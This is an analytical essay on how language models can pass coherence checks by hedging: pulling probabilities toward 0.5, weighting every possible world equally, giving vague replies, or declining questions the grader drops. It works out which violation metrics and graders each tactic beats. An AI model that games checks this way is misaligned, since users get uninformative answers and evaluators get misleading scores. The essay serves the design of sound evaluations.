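# Hedging and noncommittal answers as ways to pass coherence checks

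## What coherence checks test, and why an uncommitted answer can pass

A coherence check tests whether a system's answers to logically related questions fit together, without requiring anyone to know which answers are true. If a language model gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow and, in a separate session, a 40 percent chance of no rain, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whether or not it rains. Researchers use such checks to evaluate language models, and some now propose training on them. But answers can also fit together because they commit to very little. A model that gives 50 percent to rain and 50 percent to no rain passes, and so does a model that answers every question about the weather with "conditions may vary". Hedging means giving a less committed answer than one's information supports, and a coherence check on its own offers little protection against it.

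### Checking without an answer key

Grading normally requires an answer key, but some questions have none. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2035, and no human plays chess well enough to grade a single evaluation by the best engines. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find mistakes in such cases. The method is to ask a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way too. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning in 2026 must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. A lower number means that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, which we can tell years before the first match, though we can't tell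 which one.

Coherence checks found errors even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that outplays every human. Rotating a pawnless position or mirroring the two sides cannot change a player's prospects, yet in the worst cases shown the engine's estimate of the winning chances shifted by up to 69 percent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 52.6 percent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found incoherence in newer models too, across model families, in a test of stock-return forecasts from 15 models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored forecasts for trading days two, five and ten years away, which nobody can grade for accuracy today.

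Passing a coherence check proves much less than failing one, which proves that the model made an error. Fluri and colleagues warned that passing simple checks does not justify absolute trust in a model.

### The three checks

Write P(A) for the probability that a system states for an event A.

The **negation check** requires P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain fails because the total is 1.1. In free text, a system fails if it answers "yes" to both "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" The two questions have to be exact opposites, such as "Will over half of the Senate be women?" and "Will half or less be women?", which together cover every case.

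The **conjunction check** tests whether the probability of two events happening together is consistent with their separate probabilities. P(A and B) can be at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), because the events cannot happen together more often than either one happens. It must also be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. If rain has probability 0.8 and a late train 0.6, the two add up to 1.4, so they must overlap by at least 0.4, and the probability of both is between 0.4 and 0.6. Free-text answers would fail the check if "Ben is not coming to dinner" were followed by "Yes, Anna and Ben are both coming."

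The **paraphrase check** requires a system to give the same answer when a question is reworded. A system fails if it gives a probability of 0.55 to "Will the home team win on Saturday?" and 0.70 to "Will Saturday's match end in a victory for the home side?" It also fails if it says it is fine to take a tablet with milk but then advises against washing the tablet down with milk.

A violation score turns each failure into a number, with zero for no failure. The simplest score is the size of the gap, which is 0.1 for the rain forecasts and 0.15 for the football match. Free-text answers have no numbers to subtract, so a person or a second model has to judge whether the answers contradict each other.

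Measured incoherence depends a good deal on how the questions are asked. In their main set-up, Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. When they listed all 14 related events in a single query, incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

### Dutch books

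Gaps of different kinds are hard to compare, but betting lets us measure them all in money. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 that the fictional Clean Rivers Bill will become law before 1 January 2028, and 0.60 that it will not. Each probability becomes the price, in dollars, at which the forecaster must buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket of each kind and collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not the bill becomes law. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book.

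The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that probabilities for a finite set of events avoid a Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, scores violations by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake. The bettor in the example makes 20 cents on a total stake of two one-dollar tickets, so the score is 0.10.

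Real inconsistencies are usually smaller and take more than two bets to exploit. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last figure is 0.0334 more than the sum of the first two. A bettor who spreads one unit of stake across the three bets is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011.

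If the forecaster answers 0.50 and 0.50 on the bill, the bettor collects $1.00, pays out $1.00, and so gains nothing. The forecaster is safe, but someone who had never heard of the bill could give the same answer just as safely.

### Coherence is not accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires known outcomes. The Brier score measures it as the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for the bill scores 0.09 if it becomes law and 0.49 if it fails. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

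The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, and 0.25 from reporting either 0.5 or 0.9. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70 in 100 of the events they put at 70 percent occur.

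A forecast can be coherent even if it is absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Andrews also notes that a model can be well calibrated on many events and still contradict itself.

In practice, coherence and accuracy have tended to go together. Across the 15 models in the stock study, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared violation scores over ten kinds of check with Brier scores on real questions, and found correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the violation formula. So a violation score is some evidence of accuracy for models that haven't been trained to do well on it.

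### When the check becomes the reward

Consistency training adds a term to the reward or loss that favors lower violation scores or agreement between related answers. Andrews proposes using the Dutch-book profit as such a penalty. This is attractive because it needs no outcomes or human labels, and a developer can generate any number of related questions. He warns that coherence is not enough, since a coherent model's probabilities could be anything, and he wants the penalty used only alongside other training signals.

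The correlation with accuracy is a poor guide to what such training will do, because it presumably reflects a common cause. A model that knows little about a subject gives answers that are both wrong and inconsistent with one another, and a stronger model improves on both counts. Lowering the violation score by some other means need not improve the forecasts. Training moves the model toward whatever lowers the penalty, which could be knowing more about parliaments or claiming less about them. Claiming less is probably easier to learn, because the same pattern of response works for every question.

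Paleka and colleagues built a wrapper around GPT-4o-mini that, without any training, generated related questions and adjusted the model's forecasts until they agreed better. Violations fell on the checks the wrapper worked on, but they did not fall reliably on other checks, and the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also expect that a learning model could "Goodhart" a consistency score, meaning raise the score while losing what made it worth measuring. Early evidence supports this. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small model against a Dutch-book penalty, and in two of four runs its outputs stopped tracking the truth. In one form of this collapse, the model set every probability to 0.5.

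### Three ways to pass without committing

Suppose there is a second invented bill, the Harbour Levy Bill, and a model answers five questions about both bills. Its original answers fail all three checks. Shrinkage means moving the stated probabilities toward 0.5 by a common factor. The table shows how the answers change as they move halfway to 0.5 and then all the way.

| | Original | Halfway to 0.5 | At 0.5 |
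|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Rivers becomes law before 2028 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Clean Rivers does not become law before 2028 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The Clean Rivers question, reworded | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Harbour Levy becomes law before 2028 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both become law before 2028 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| *Negation gap* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| *Paraphrase gap* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
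| *Conjunction gap* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

Every gap shrinks as the probabilities do. The model gains no information about either bill, and by the last column its answers no longer rank Clean Rivers as likelier to pass than Harbour Levy. That column is an uninformative solution, a way of answering that scores perfectly on the checks but carries no information about the questions.

More checks would help somewhat. If the model must also give the probability that Harbour Levy passes given that Clean Rivers does, answering 0.5 everywhere fails, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25 and the model has given 0.5 to both bills passing. Violations of this conditional check also tracked accuracy best on the prediction-market questions of Paleka and colleagues, with a correlation as high as 0.92. But a model can still pass the check by treating the bills as two separate coin flips and giving 0.25 to both passing.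 Those answers satisfy every law of probability but are as uninformative as answering 0.5 everywhere.

Abstention means declining to answer. If the model replies "I don't know" to all five questions, there are no numbers to add or compare, so the result depends on how the grader handles missing answers. A grader that skips incomplete sets records no violation on any of the three checks. Andrews and Sarkar prevented this by accepting only a number between 0 and 1 and repeating the query after a refusal. This rule is sensible, but it still allows a model to give a noncommittal answer of 0.5.

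A vague answer is hard to contradict because it is compatible with so many outcomes. Suppose a model is asked whether the Clean Rivers Bill will become law before 2028 and replies, "It has momentum, but serious obstacles remain." Asked whether the bill will fail to become law by then, it says, "It could fall short, though its supporters are still active." It answers a reworded version of the first question with "passage is possible if the committee moves in time", and when asked whether this bill and a second one will both pass, it says "one cannot rule out that both succeed". A judge will find no contradiction in the negation pair, the paraphrase pair or the conjunction, because all four replies would remain defensible whether the bills passed or failed. Such replies are also harder to count than "I don't know" because they look like answers.

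### Hedging and honest uncertainty

An uncommitted answer can still be a good one if it honestly reflects the uncertainty in the system's information. For a fair coin, 0.5 is the right probability, and anyone who gave another number would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Dragonevskiy likewise treats a probability near 0.5 as the honest answer for statements about made-up things, where there is no fact to know.

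Whether an answer is honest or a hedge depends on the information the model has, so the answer alone can't reveal which it is. Two models might both give the Clean Rivers Bill a 0.5 probability of becoming law. One has only the information that the bill exists and that about half of such bills become law. The other's information includes a report that the bill passed its final vote last week and needs only a signature, which has never been withheld. The first model's answer is honest and the second's is a hedge, but the two answers get the same violation score. An answer of 0.5 can also be a hedge when a model has little information. If instead only one bill in twenty becomes law in that parliament, and the model has learned this from its training text, it should give a probability of about 0.05 to a bill it has no other information about.

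A model can hedge or express honest uncertainty without intending to. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, a grader scores the model's answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. If the grader penalizes "it depends" less than a definite claim, that answer will become more common, whether or not anything inside the model represents the check or aims to get around it.

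## How moving probabilities toward 0.5 lowers a violation score

When a model moves its probabilities for an event and its opposite toward 0.5, any contradiction between them shrinks in exact proportion to the move. Under some scoring formulas, the violation score falls even faster.

### The arithmetic of shrinkage

Suppose a model gives an event the probability p and the event's opposite the probability q. The two should add up to 1, so the negation error is p + q − 1. Shrinkage replaces each probability p with 0.5 + a(p − 0.5), where a is a number between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 changes nothing, and setting a = 0 turns every answer into 0.5. After shrinkage, the negation error is

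[0.5 + a(p − 0.5)] + [0.5 + a(q − 0.5)] − 1 = a(p + q − 1).

Multiplying each probability's distance from 0.5 by a also multiplies the error by a. Suppose a model gives the Clean Rivers Bill a 0.80 chance of becoming law and a 0.40 chance of not becoming law. These add up to 1.20, so the error is 0.20. With a = 0.1, the answers become 0.53 and 0.49, which add up to 1.02 and pass a check that allows errors of up to 0.02. A smaller a would pass a stricter check, so the model can meet any tolerance above zero.

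Shrinkage also multiplies the paraphrase gap and the amount by which P(A and B) exceeds P(A) by a, since each is the difference between two probabilities. The lower limit on a conjunction is even easier to satisfy. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.7 to A and B together, when the probability of both must be at least 0.8. Moving a sixth of the way to 0.5 turns these answers into 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, which removes the violation because the minimum is P(A) + P(B) − 1 and both of those probabilities fell.

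On a negation pair, this works only if the probabilities move toward 0.5. If a model pulled every answer toward 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would move toward a total of 1.4 instead of 1. This may explain an odd result from Andrews and Sarkar, who added irrelevant notes to some of their prompts. One of the notes that raised incoherence most was a comment from the user, "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The same comment appeared in the prompts for both the event and its opposite.

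Mild shrinkage preserves the information in the model's answers. As long as a is above zero, the model still gives likelier events higher probabilities, and someone who knew a could recover the original answers. But users don't know a, and someone who takes 0.53 at face value will think the bill is about as likely to fail as to pass.

### An extra reward for leaving the extremes

The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues measures the guaranteed profit of a bettor who trades with a market maker whose prices change with each trade. Using natural logarithms, a bettor who moves the price of an event from p to r earns log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

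To exploit a negation error, the bettor moves the price of the event to r and the price of its opposite to 1 − r. The total profit is 2 log r − log(p(1 − q)) if the event happens and 2 log(1 − r) − log((1 − p)q) if it doesn't. The bettor chooses r to make these equal, which locks in a profit of

V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

The table works this out for five pairs of answers.

| Event | Opposite | Negation error | Violation V |
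|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.043 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0158 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 0.745 | 0.275 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

Moving the pair (0.70, 0.50) halfway toward 0.5 gives (0.60, 0.50). This halves the error but cuts the violation V to about a quarter, because V is roughly the square of the error when the probabilities are near 0.5. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, so (0.60, 0.50) just fails and (0.59, 0.50) passes.

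The pairs (0.99, 0.05) and (0.52, 0.52) have the same error of 0.04, but the violation is about ten times larger for the first pair, which is nearer the extremes. The first pair fails the check and the second passes. Moving the first pair halfway toward 0.5 gives (0.745, 0.275), which cuts the violation by a factor of about 30 but the error only by half.

This sensitivity is deliberate and makes sense for measuring a model. Giving the opposite event 0.05 implies 0.95 for the event itself, and moving from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Paleka and colleagues objected to earlier metrics that treated the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) as equally bad. As a training reward, though, the formula encourages a model to move its probabilities away from 0 and 1 even when an extreme answer is right.

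Their second metric has the same tendency. It divides the error by the noise expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times. That noise is greatest at 0.5, so the same error scores lower there. The threshold for failure is 0.129, so (0.99, 0.05) fails with a score of 0.166, while (0.52, 0.52) passes with 0.057. The Dutch-book profit that Andrews proposes is half the error for any negation pair, wherever the pair lies, so shrinkage lowers it only by the same proportion as the error.

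### Where answering 0.5 to everything fails

A model that answers 0.5 to everything fails three of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues, including the conditional check on the two bills. They mention three checks that such a model would pass, and their formulas show that it would also pass the other four, including the simple conjunction check. The table gives the violation for answering 0.5 to everything, calculated from their definition, next to the average they measured for GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from news articles.

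| What must hold | With 0.5 everywhere | Violation | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.5 against 1.0 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.25 against 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.125 against 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.084 |

A model that always answers 0.5 would have an average violation of about 0.042 across all ten checks. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.030 on the news questions, so it would look more consistent than that model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 0.06 and would look less consistent.

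Always answering 0.5 also fails a coherence check on any question with three exclusive options. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election and a forecaster gives each of them 0.5, the total is 1.5. A bettor can sell the forecaster a one-dollar ticket on each candidate for 50 cents, pay out on one of them and keep 50 cents. Shrinkage can even make coherent probabilities incoherent. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1, but moving each halfway to 0.5 gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30, which add up to 1.25. With n exclusive options, shrinkage multiplies the old error by a and then adds (1 − a)(n/2 − 1), which is zero only when n is 2.

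We can also catch a model that always answers 0.5 with yes-or-no questions, by asking about A, about A with B, and about A without B. If the Clean Rivers Bill becomes law, it does so either with the Harbour Levy Bill or without it, so the probabilities of those two outcomes must add up to the probability that Clean Rivers becomes law at all. A model that answers 0.5 to all three questions breaks this rule, because the two outcomes add up to 1.0 while its probability for Clean Rivers becoming law is 0.5.

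The stock study by Andrews and Sarkar has this protection. They divided each stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges, which gives 14 events. Answering 0.5 to all of them would let a bettor make 0.25 per unit of stake, a worse result than that of any of the 15 models they tested.

Experiments on real forecasts fit this arithmetic. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search and grouped each question with about six related ones, which could include its opposite, a set of exclusive alternatives, and a chain of ever broader events. One of the adjustments they tried used only the forecast numbers, pulling each one toward its group's average. This compresses the answers, as pulling them toward 0.5 does, although the group average may not be 0.5. Violations fell by 24 percent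 on the chains and 15 percent on the negation pairs, but by only 1 percent on the sets of several alternatives. This is as expected, because identical answers always satisfy a chain but rarely add up to 1 across several options. The Brier score improved by less than 1 percent.

Yuan and colleagues also stretched the forecasts away from 0.5, because earlier work had found that language models tend to hedge toward it. Violations on questions whose probabilities must add up to 1 rose by 28 percent, and the Brier score got 1.7 percent worse. The stretching seems to have gone too far for this forecaster. But a developer who looked only at the violation score would have learned to avoid stretching even for a forecaster that hedged too much.

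### Equal weight on every possible world

Richer checks rule out answering 0.5 to every question, but a forecaster can still pass by treating the two bills as separate coin flips. This gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four possible worlds: both bills become law, only Clean Rivers does, only Harbour Levy does, or neither does. At least one bill becomes law in three of the four, so that event gets 0.75. The same method works for any list of questions. The forecaster lists every possible world, counts those in which the event happens and divides by the total.

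Further coherence checks cannot close this gap either. By de Finetti's theorem, answers are coherent whenever some probability distribution fits them, and equal weight on every world is a probability distribution. Andrews presents it as a strength of his penalty that it captures everything coherence implies for a given set of answers, so no additional test of the same answers could find a fault it missed. This is a real strength, but it also means that no such test can catch an uninformative forecaster who passes.

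In the stock study, this forecaster would give each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25, and so would answer 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on whether the event covers one, two or three ranges. The guaranteed profit from betting against these answers is zero, so the forecaster would beat all 15 models on coherence. Its Brier score over the 14 events would be 0.214 whichever range the return fell in. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so the forecaster would also be more accurate than the least accurate model, without using any stock data.

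Shrinkage also works here, but the target is now the forecast that gives every world equal weight, which has a profit of zero. Andrews and Sarkar note that their profit measure is convex, so the profit against a blend of two forecasts is never more than the same blend of the two profits. If a model moves its answers nine tenths of the way toward the equal-weight forecast, the profit falls by at least nine tenths, however many events the check covers.

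It is less clear how hard equal weighting would be for a model to learn. Paleka and colleagues expect that being consistent across a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. That seems right for most ways of being consistent, but equal weighting requires only the logic of the questions, not facts about the world. A model could get a long way with the rule "0.5 for a plain question, 0.25 for 'both', 0.75 for 'either'", which it can apply from the wording alone. Richer checks make hedging harder, but not impossible. The rule breaks down for questions such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1 percent and by at least 5 percent, because the wording doesn't reveal how many worlds there are. The model also has to count the same worlds each time. It would be inconsistent if it answered 0.5 to "Will Lee win?" when treating it as a yes-or-no question, but one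 third when it remembered that there are three candidates.

Putting all the weight on a single world is as coherent as spreading it equally. In the stock study, a forecaster certain that the return would fall in one particular range would have a guaranteed loss of zero and the same violation score as one who gave every range equal weight. The certain forecaster's Brier score would be 0 on the days they were right and 0.57 on the days they were wrong.

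A model that still makes occasional mistakes while learning might shift its answers toward 0.5, because a mistake produces a larger violation when its probabilities are extreme. If a confident model loses track of which question is the opposite and answers 0.99 to both, its violation under the arbitrage metric is about 3.2, compared with 0.04 for a cautious model that answers 0.6 to both.

### Consistency and accuracy in existing models

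None of this shows that consistent models are usually hedging. Paleka and colleagues tested how consistency relates to accuracy using 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. A language model combined the questions into logically related groups, and the researchers discarded groups whose logic was wrong. They put each question separately to eight models, with and without asking for written reasoning first. Most of these forecasters answered the questions in 5,000 groups.

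The analysis left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question, because they would have made the correlation look stronger than it was. Arbitrage violations, averaged over the ten checks, correlated with Brier scores at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. Scores on a standard test of college-level knowledge were slightly worse predictors, at 0.55 and 0.38.

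The correlations behind this average vary widely between checks. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with fewer negation errors tended to be less accurate. The three checks with the highest correlations on the news questions, between 0.63 and 0.75, were the three that a model fails by answering 0.5 to everything. This could mean that hedging weakens the link between accuracy and the easier checks. But one of those three had a correlation of only 0.20 on the site questions, and with so few forecasters the pattern may be a coincidence.

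Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger rank correlation, 0.91, in newer models. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 cases. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns without its name and forecast the next day's return. The guaranteed profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

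Coherence distinguished the models much better than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. Some models' training data extended past the test dates and may have included some of the outcomes, which could have improved their Brier scores. The study also covers only one task, which nobody forecasts very well, so the ranking might differ for elections or court cases.

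### Why the correlation may not survive training

The models in these studies were not trained on the checks, so the correlations cover only the combinations of coherence and accuracy that ordinary training produces. A forecaster that gives every world equal weight is perfectly coherent but nearly useless. The 15 models in the stock study did not include one, so no amount of data on them could show whether the correlation would hold if it were included. Training on a violation score can produce forecasters unlike any in the sample.

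Paleka and colleagues tested how lowering violations affects accuracy, using their wrapper around GPT-4o-mini, which adjusts forecasts until they agree. Four rounds of adjustment on negation cut the negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Results also got worse on the three checks that a forecaster fails by always answering 0.5.

Hedging may be part of the reason. If the model gives 0.2 to an event and 0.2 to its opposite, the adjustment sets both to 0.5. Hedging can't be the only reason, because the score on the conjunction check also got worse, and answering 0.5 everywhere passes that check. Adjusting for paraphrases instead improved the Brier score to 0.175. Lowering violations can therefore make forecasts more or less accurate, depending on the adjustment.

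Yuan and colleagues got similarly mixed results with GPT-5.1. When they showed the model a group of its own forecasts and asked it to make them consistent, it removed every violation, but its Brier score got 4 percent worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers also removed every violation, and improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent.

Their best results came from a smaller model trained to revise the forecasts, using both known outcomes and a consistency penalty. It cut negation errors by 89 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. When they retrained the model without the penalty, the Brier score improved by 9.7 percent, which is not a statistically meaningful difference from 9.3. Violations on questions whose probabilities must add up to 1 fell by 52 percent instead of 86. So the penalty made the forecasts more consistent, but there is no sign that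 it made them more accurate.

Training on outcomes alone can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to forecast events with known outcomes. Arbitrage violations on the checks of Paleka and colleagues fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the conjunction check, but consistency on negation got worse. One possible reason is that training made the model more willing to commit, which would move its probabilities away from 0.5 and enlarge any negation errors it hadn't corrected.

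## When declining to answer is the best policy for the grader in use

The forecasters discussed so far had to give a number. A model that is also allowed to reply "I don't know" can avoid contradicting itself by leaving one of the questions unanswered. Whether this improves its score depends on how the grader scores a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

### The confidence threshold

Start with a grader that has the answer key. It awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can expect c − k(1 − c) points from giving it. This beats the 0 points for declining when

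c > k/(1 + k).

Suppose someone asks what year the Clean Rivers Bill first came before parliament, and the model is 70 percent sure it was 2025.

| Penalty k | Threshold k/(1 + k) | Expected points from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

The model should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 or 1 and decline if it is 9, even though its knowledge is the same in each case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the desired confidence threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.75 therefore requires a penalty of 3, though the paper mistakenly prints 2.

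A grader can make declining the best choice without negative marks. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −k and declining 0. If we add k to every score and divide by 1 + k, a right answer still earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns k/(1 + k). The credit for declining then equals the confidence below which declining is the better choice. For example, if a grader gives 0.9 points for "I don't know", declining is better for anyone less than 90 percent sure.

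So "I don't know" can be an honest answer if the model's information doesn't support enough confidence to meet the threshold, but it is a hedge if the information does.

### Graders that check only consistency

A coherence check has no answer key, so a model's chance of being right doesn't affect its score. The score depends on whether two answers agree and on how the grader treats a pair with a missing answer. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of related questions and contradicts itself on 20, for a consistency rate of 80 percent. It then learns to decline 30 of the pairs, including 15 of the inconsistent ones, while its answers to the other 70 stay the same.

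| Treatment of declined pairs | Consistency rate after declining 30 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the count | 65 of 70, or 92.9 percent | Answer only the safest pairs |
| Counted as consistent | 95 of 100, or 95 percent | Decline everything |
| Counted as failures | 65 of 100, or 65 percent | Always answer |

If the grader drops declined pairs, declining the 30 pairs raises the rate from 80 to 92.9 percent without improving any belief. Dropping a pair raises the rate whenever that pair is less likely to be consistent than the average one. Once the average is 92.9 percent, declining a pair with a 90 percent chance of being consistent raises the rate too. The average, and with it the threshold for answering, keeps rising until the model answers only a few pairs it is sure about. With an answer key, the penalty sets the threshold, which stays fixed.

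The 30 refusals may still be good for users. Half of the declined pairs were inconsistent, compared with 5 of the 70 that remain, so the model tended to decline where it was more likely to contradict itself. Declining at random would have left the consistency rate at about 80 percent. A model that contradicts itself on a subject probably knows little about it, so "I don't know" may well be the honest reply. But the higher consistency rate is not evidence that the model learned anything about the questions.

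A single refusal can also remove several checks. In the earlier example with two bills, all three checks used the plain question about Clean Rivers, so a grader that drops incomplete sets would find no violation if the model declined to answer that question.

In training, dropping a declined pair often amounts to counting it as consistent. If the penalty is a sum of violations, a declined pair adds nothing to it, just like a perfectly consistent pair, so a model that declines everything gets a penalty of zero.

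Counting declined pairs as failures stops this, but it rewards the model for guessing by a fixed rule, such as saying yes to every plain question and no to every negated one, or giving 0.5 to both. If the model does this on the 30 pairs it used to decline, all 30 become consistent and the rate reaches 95 percent. If it does this on all 100 pairs, the rate is 100 percent.

A milder penalty for declining doesn't help either. Suppose the grader awards 1 point for a consistent pair, 0 for a declined one and −k for an inconsistent one. By the same algebra as before, the model should answer when the chance that its answers agree is above k/(1 + k). Repeating a fixed guess always produces a consistent pair, so it beats declining whatever the value of k. If the grader checked answers against a key instead, a fixed guess on an unfamiliar question would often be wrong, and a large enough k would make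 declining the better choice.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a consistency score with the same weakness. It tests whether a model keeps choosing the same option when the question or the options change in form. The score for a question is 0 if the model's favored option changes. Otherwise it is 1 minus a deduction for how much that option's probability moves. With four options, a model that always favored the same one with a probability of 26 percent, barely above chance, would get full marks. Artificial Analysis limits the effect by giving this score 15 percent of the weight in its Decision Index and the other 85 percent to tests with known answers.

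### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models have the opposite fault, because they don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up details.

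Under right-or-wrong grading, declining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is trivial, but they think the result explains why models still make things up after developers have trained them not to. If two models have the same knowledge, one that guesses when unsure will score higher on nearly every leaderboard than one that declines to answer. Developers who optimize for leaderboards will therefore end up with models that guess.

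"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A coherence check would catch this, because the dates contradict one another. Answering "I don't know" would remove the contradiction, but so would giving the same wrong date every time.

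Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, in benchmarks developers already care about rather than in new hallucination tests. A single model could then do best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas with an unstated threshold, a model that often declines to answer does best under some penalties and one that rarely declines does best under others. An evaluator could check whether a model adjusts by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

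The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues say much the same about the grading problem, and some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the argument that extra hallucination tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

A more serious difficulty is that models may ignore a penalty even when the instructions state it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, on questions from school mathematics, medical examinations and graduate-level science. The models were allowed to decline and were told that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. They typically declined less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent wrong. With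 a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10 percent wrong loses about 9 points per question, while declining them all would have scored zero.

This suggests that new instructions alone will do little for models whose training rewarded any answer over none. It doesn't refute the proposal, which is about what developers will train for once the benchmarks change.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

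Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. As at the start of this section, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who the liars are. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard.

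| Penalty in training | Threshold | Declined, easy puzzles | Declined, hard puzzles | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | near 0% | near 0% | about 15% |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 5–15% | 60–95% | under 2% |
| 10 | 0.91 | about 10% | over 95% | under 1% |
| 20 | 0.95 | all | all | none |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model learned to answer every puzzle. With penalties from 1 to 10, it declined mostly on the hard puzzles, so it had learned something about which of its answers were doubtful. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline every puzzle.

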